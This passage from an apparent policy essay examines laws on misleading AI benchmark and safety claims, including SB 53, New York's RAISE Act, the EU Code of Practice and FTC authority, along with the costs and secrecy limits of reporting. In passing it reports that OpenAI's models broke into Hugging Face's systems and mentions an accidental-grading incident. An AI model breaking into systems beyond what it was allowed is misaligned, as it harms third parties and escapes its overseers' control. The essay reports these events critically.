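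The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's initial stock market value. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so smaller ones are subject to the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk but not to the fine. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while considering the bill.

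### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York copied California's ban almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same good-faith exception. It is stricter in other respects, such as requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect, so as of December 2026 nobody can yet break it.

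Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. For each of these models, signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. STREAM has a similar rule about evidence that would change a conclusion.

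However, the full reports go to the regulator, and the public gets at most a summary. The Commission can fine a developer for answering a formal request with misleading information. A misleading bar in a launch chart would instead fall under European consumer law.

### Consumer protection law and the federal inquiry

In the United States, the law most likely to cover a misleading chart is the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent, and it warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline claim.

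This standard fits several of the launch posts. Programmers choose models partly by their coding scores, so a chart that exaggerates a lead could affect what they buy. Meta's inconspicuous note about its special Llama 4 and OpenAI's footnote about Astra's harness might not be adequate defences. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 promised notices but left out the hidden safeguard. This might be an even clearer case, because it concerned what customers were paying for.

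A misrepresentation can therefore matter little for safety and still be material to the FTC. The agency can also act against false safety claims if they are likely to affect customers' choices.

| Law | Could it reach a misleading coding chart? | Could it reach a misleading statement about catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable |
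| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Yes, with the same exception |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes, in signatories' reports to the regulator |
| FTC's power over deceptive practices | Yes, if it could affect customers' choices | Yes, on the same condition |

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in summer 2026, and it has confirmed that it subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, which could include launch posts.

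On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The company had also warned investors that it would probably face more government scrutiny than its competitors. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the safety incidents, rather than charts, seem to have prompted this inquiry. But a standard as broad as "deceptive" gives officials a lot of freedom to choose whom to pursue, which is a reason to have more specific reporting rules as well.

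States have gone further and sued OpenAI. In October a group of state attorneys general accused it of violating consumer protection laws by misleading users about its chatbot's safety. California's attorney general filed another case in November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the suit as accusing the company of deceptive safety claims. The allegations concern what OpenAI said about its products' safety and how it handled dangerous models, so even if the suits succeed, they may not settle whether a misleading benchmark chart is illegal.

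### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Developers could object that this reporting would cost money and delay useful products. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria, and that a template might even save time. Their reply is plausible for details the testers already know. Drawing charts from data and keeping a changelog should also cost very little.

Repeated runs and fair tests of rivals cost more. ARC Prize's best result for Astra with the standard harness cost $26,098, so five such runs would cost about $130,000. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford this, but a university laboratory might not be able to. A sensible compromise would be to require repeated runs only when a developer claims a lead small enough to be due to chance. Some delay before release may also be worthwhile. STREAM includes a criterion on how long the safety team had to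 consider the results before release, and Robinson complained that OpenAI left too little time for care.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because a full account of how testers got dangerous answers out of a model could help others do the same. McCaslin and colleagues do not penalise a developer for leaving out sensitive details if the developer confirms in the report that it gave those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for the relevant point. SB 53 also allows redactions, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

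Outside confirmation is better than a bare redaction because readers don't have to rely only on the developer's word. The California rule is weaker because it also protects trade secrets, and the developer makes the first decision about what counts as one. For example, Redwood could not fully assess the effect of the accidental grading, partly because OpenAI kept its total amount of training secret. None of these concerns applies to the settings of an ordinary coding test, the number of questions in a hallucination test or an old score in a changelog.

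Companies might also learn to fill in the forms without testing any better. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, an evaluator can ask whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, instead of asking how the developer made the test. They also had five people grade two reports using a late draft, then clarified the wording based on the graders' feedback.

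But they acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. Staufer and colleagues likewise give full marks to a report that admits it had no review and justifies that choice. High marks for reporting are therefore no evidence that a model is safe, but good reporting does let outsiders see the flaws and argue about them. Some rules are also easier than others to satisfy without doing the work well. A developer can describe its elicitation at length without having tried hard, but if it prints the wrong settings beside a public benchmark score, someone can rerun the test and find out.

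### Whether penalties discourage disclosure

The last objection is that punishing false statements will make companies say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that a company would be safest not talking about catastrophic risk at all, even in interviews and blog posts. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.3-Codex lends this some support, because critics took much of their evidence from a note OpenAI had chosen to put in the system card.

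SB 53 partly answers the objection by making some disclosures compulsory. A large developer can't avoid risk by omitting its assessments from its reports, because that is also a violation. The good-faith exception protects careful statements that turn out to be wrong, and the low maximum penalty limits the risk of disclosing. Companies may not find the law very burdensome. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI made the request after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so it may also have been trying to repair its reputation.

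The worry remains for voluntary disclosures, such as an early account of an incident or an admission that an old figure was wrong. Regulators could reduce it by treating a prompt, dated correction as evidence of good faith and reserving the largest penalties for errors that a company knew about and did not correct. Anthropic would then have little to fear from announcing that its first Sonnet 5 chart was wrong, and OpenAI would have had a reason to explain its Astra revisions before a reporter found them.
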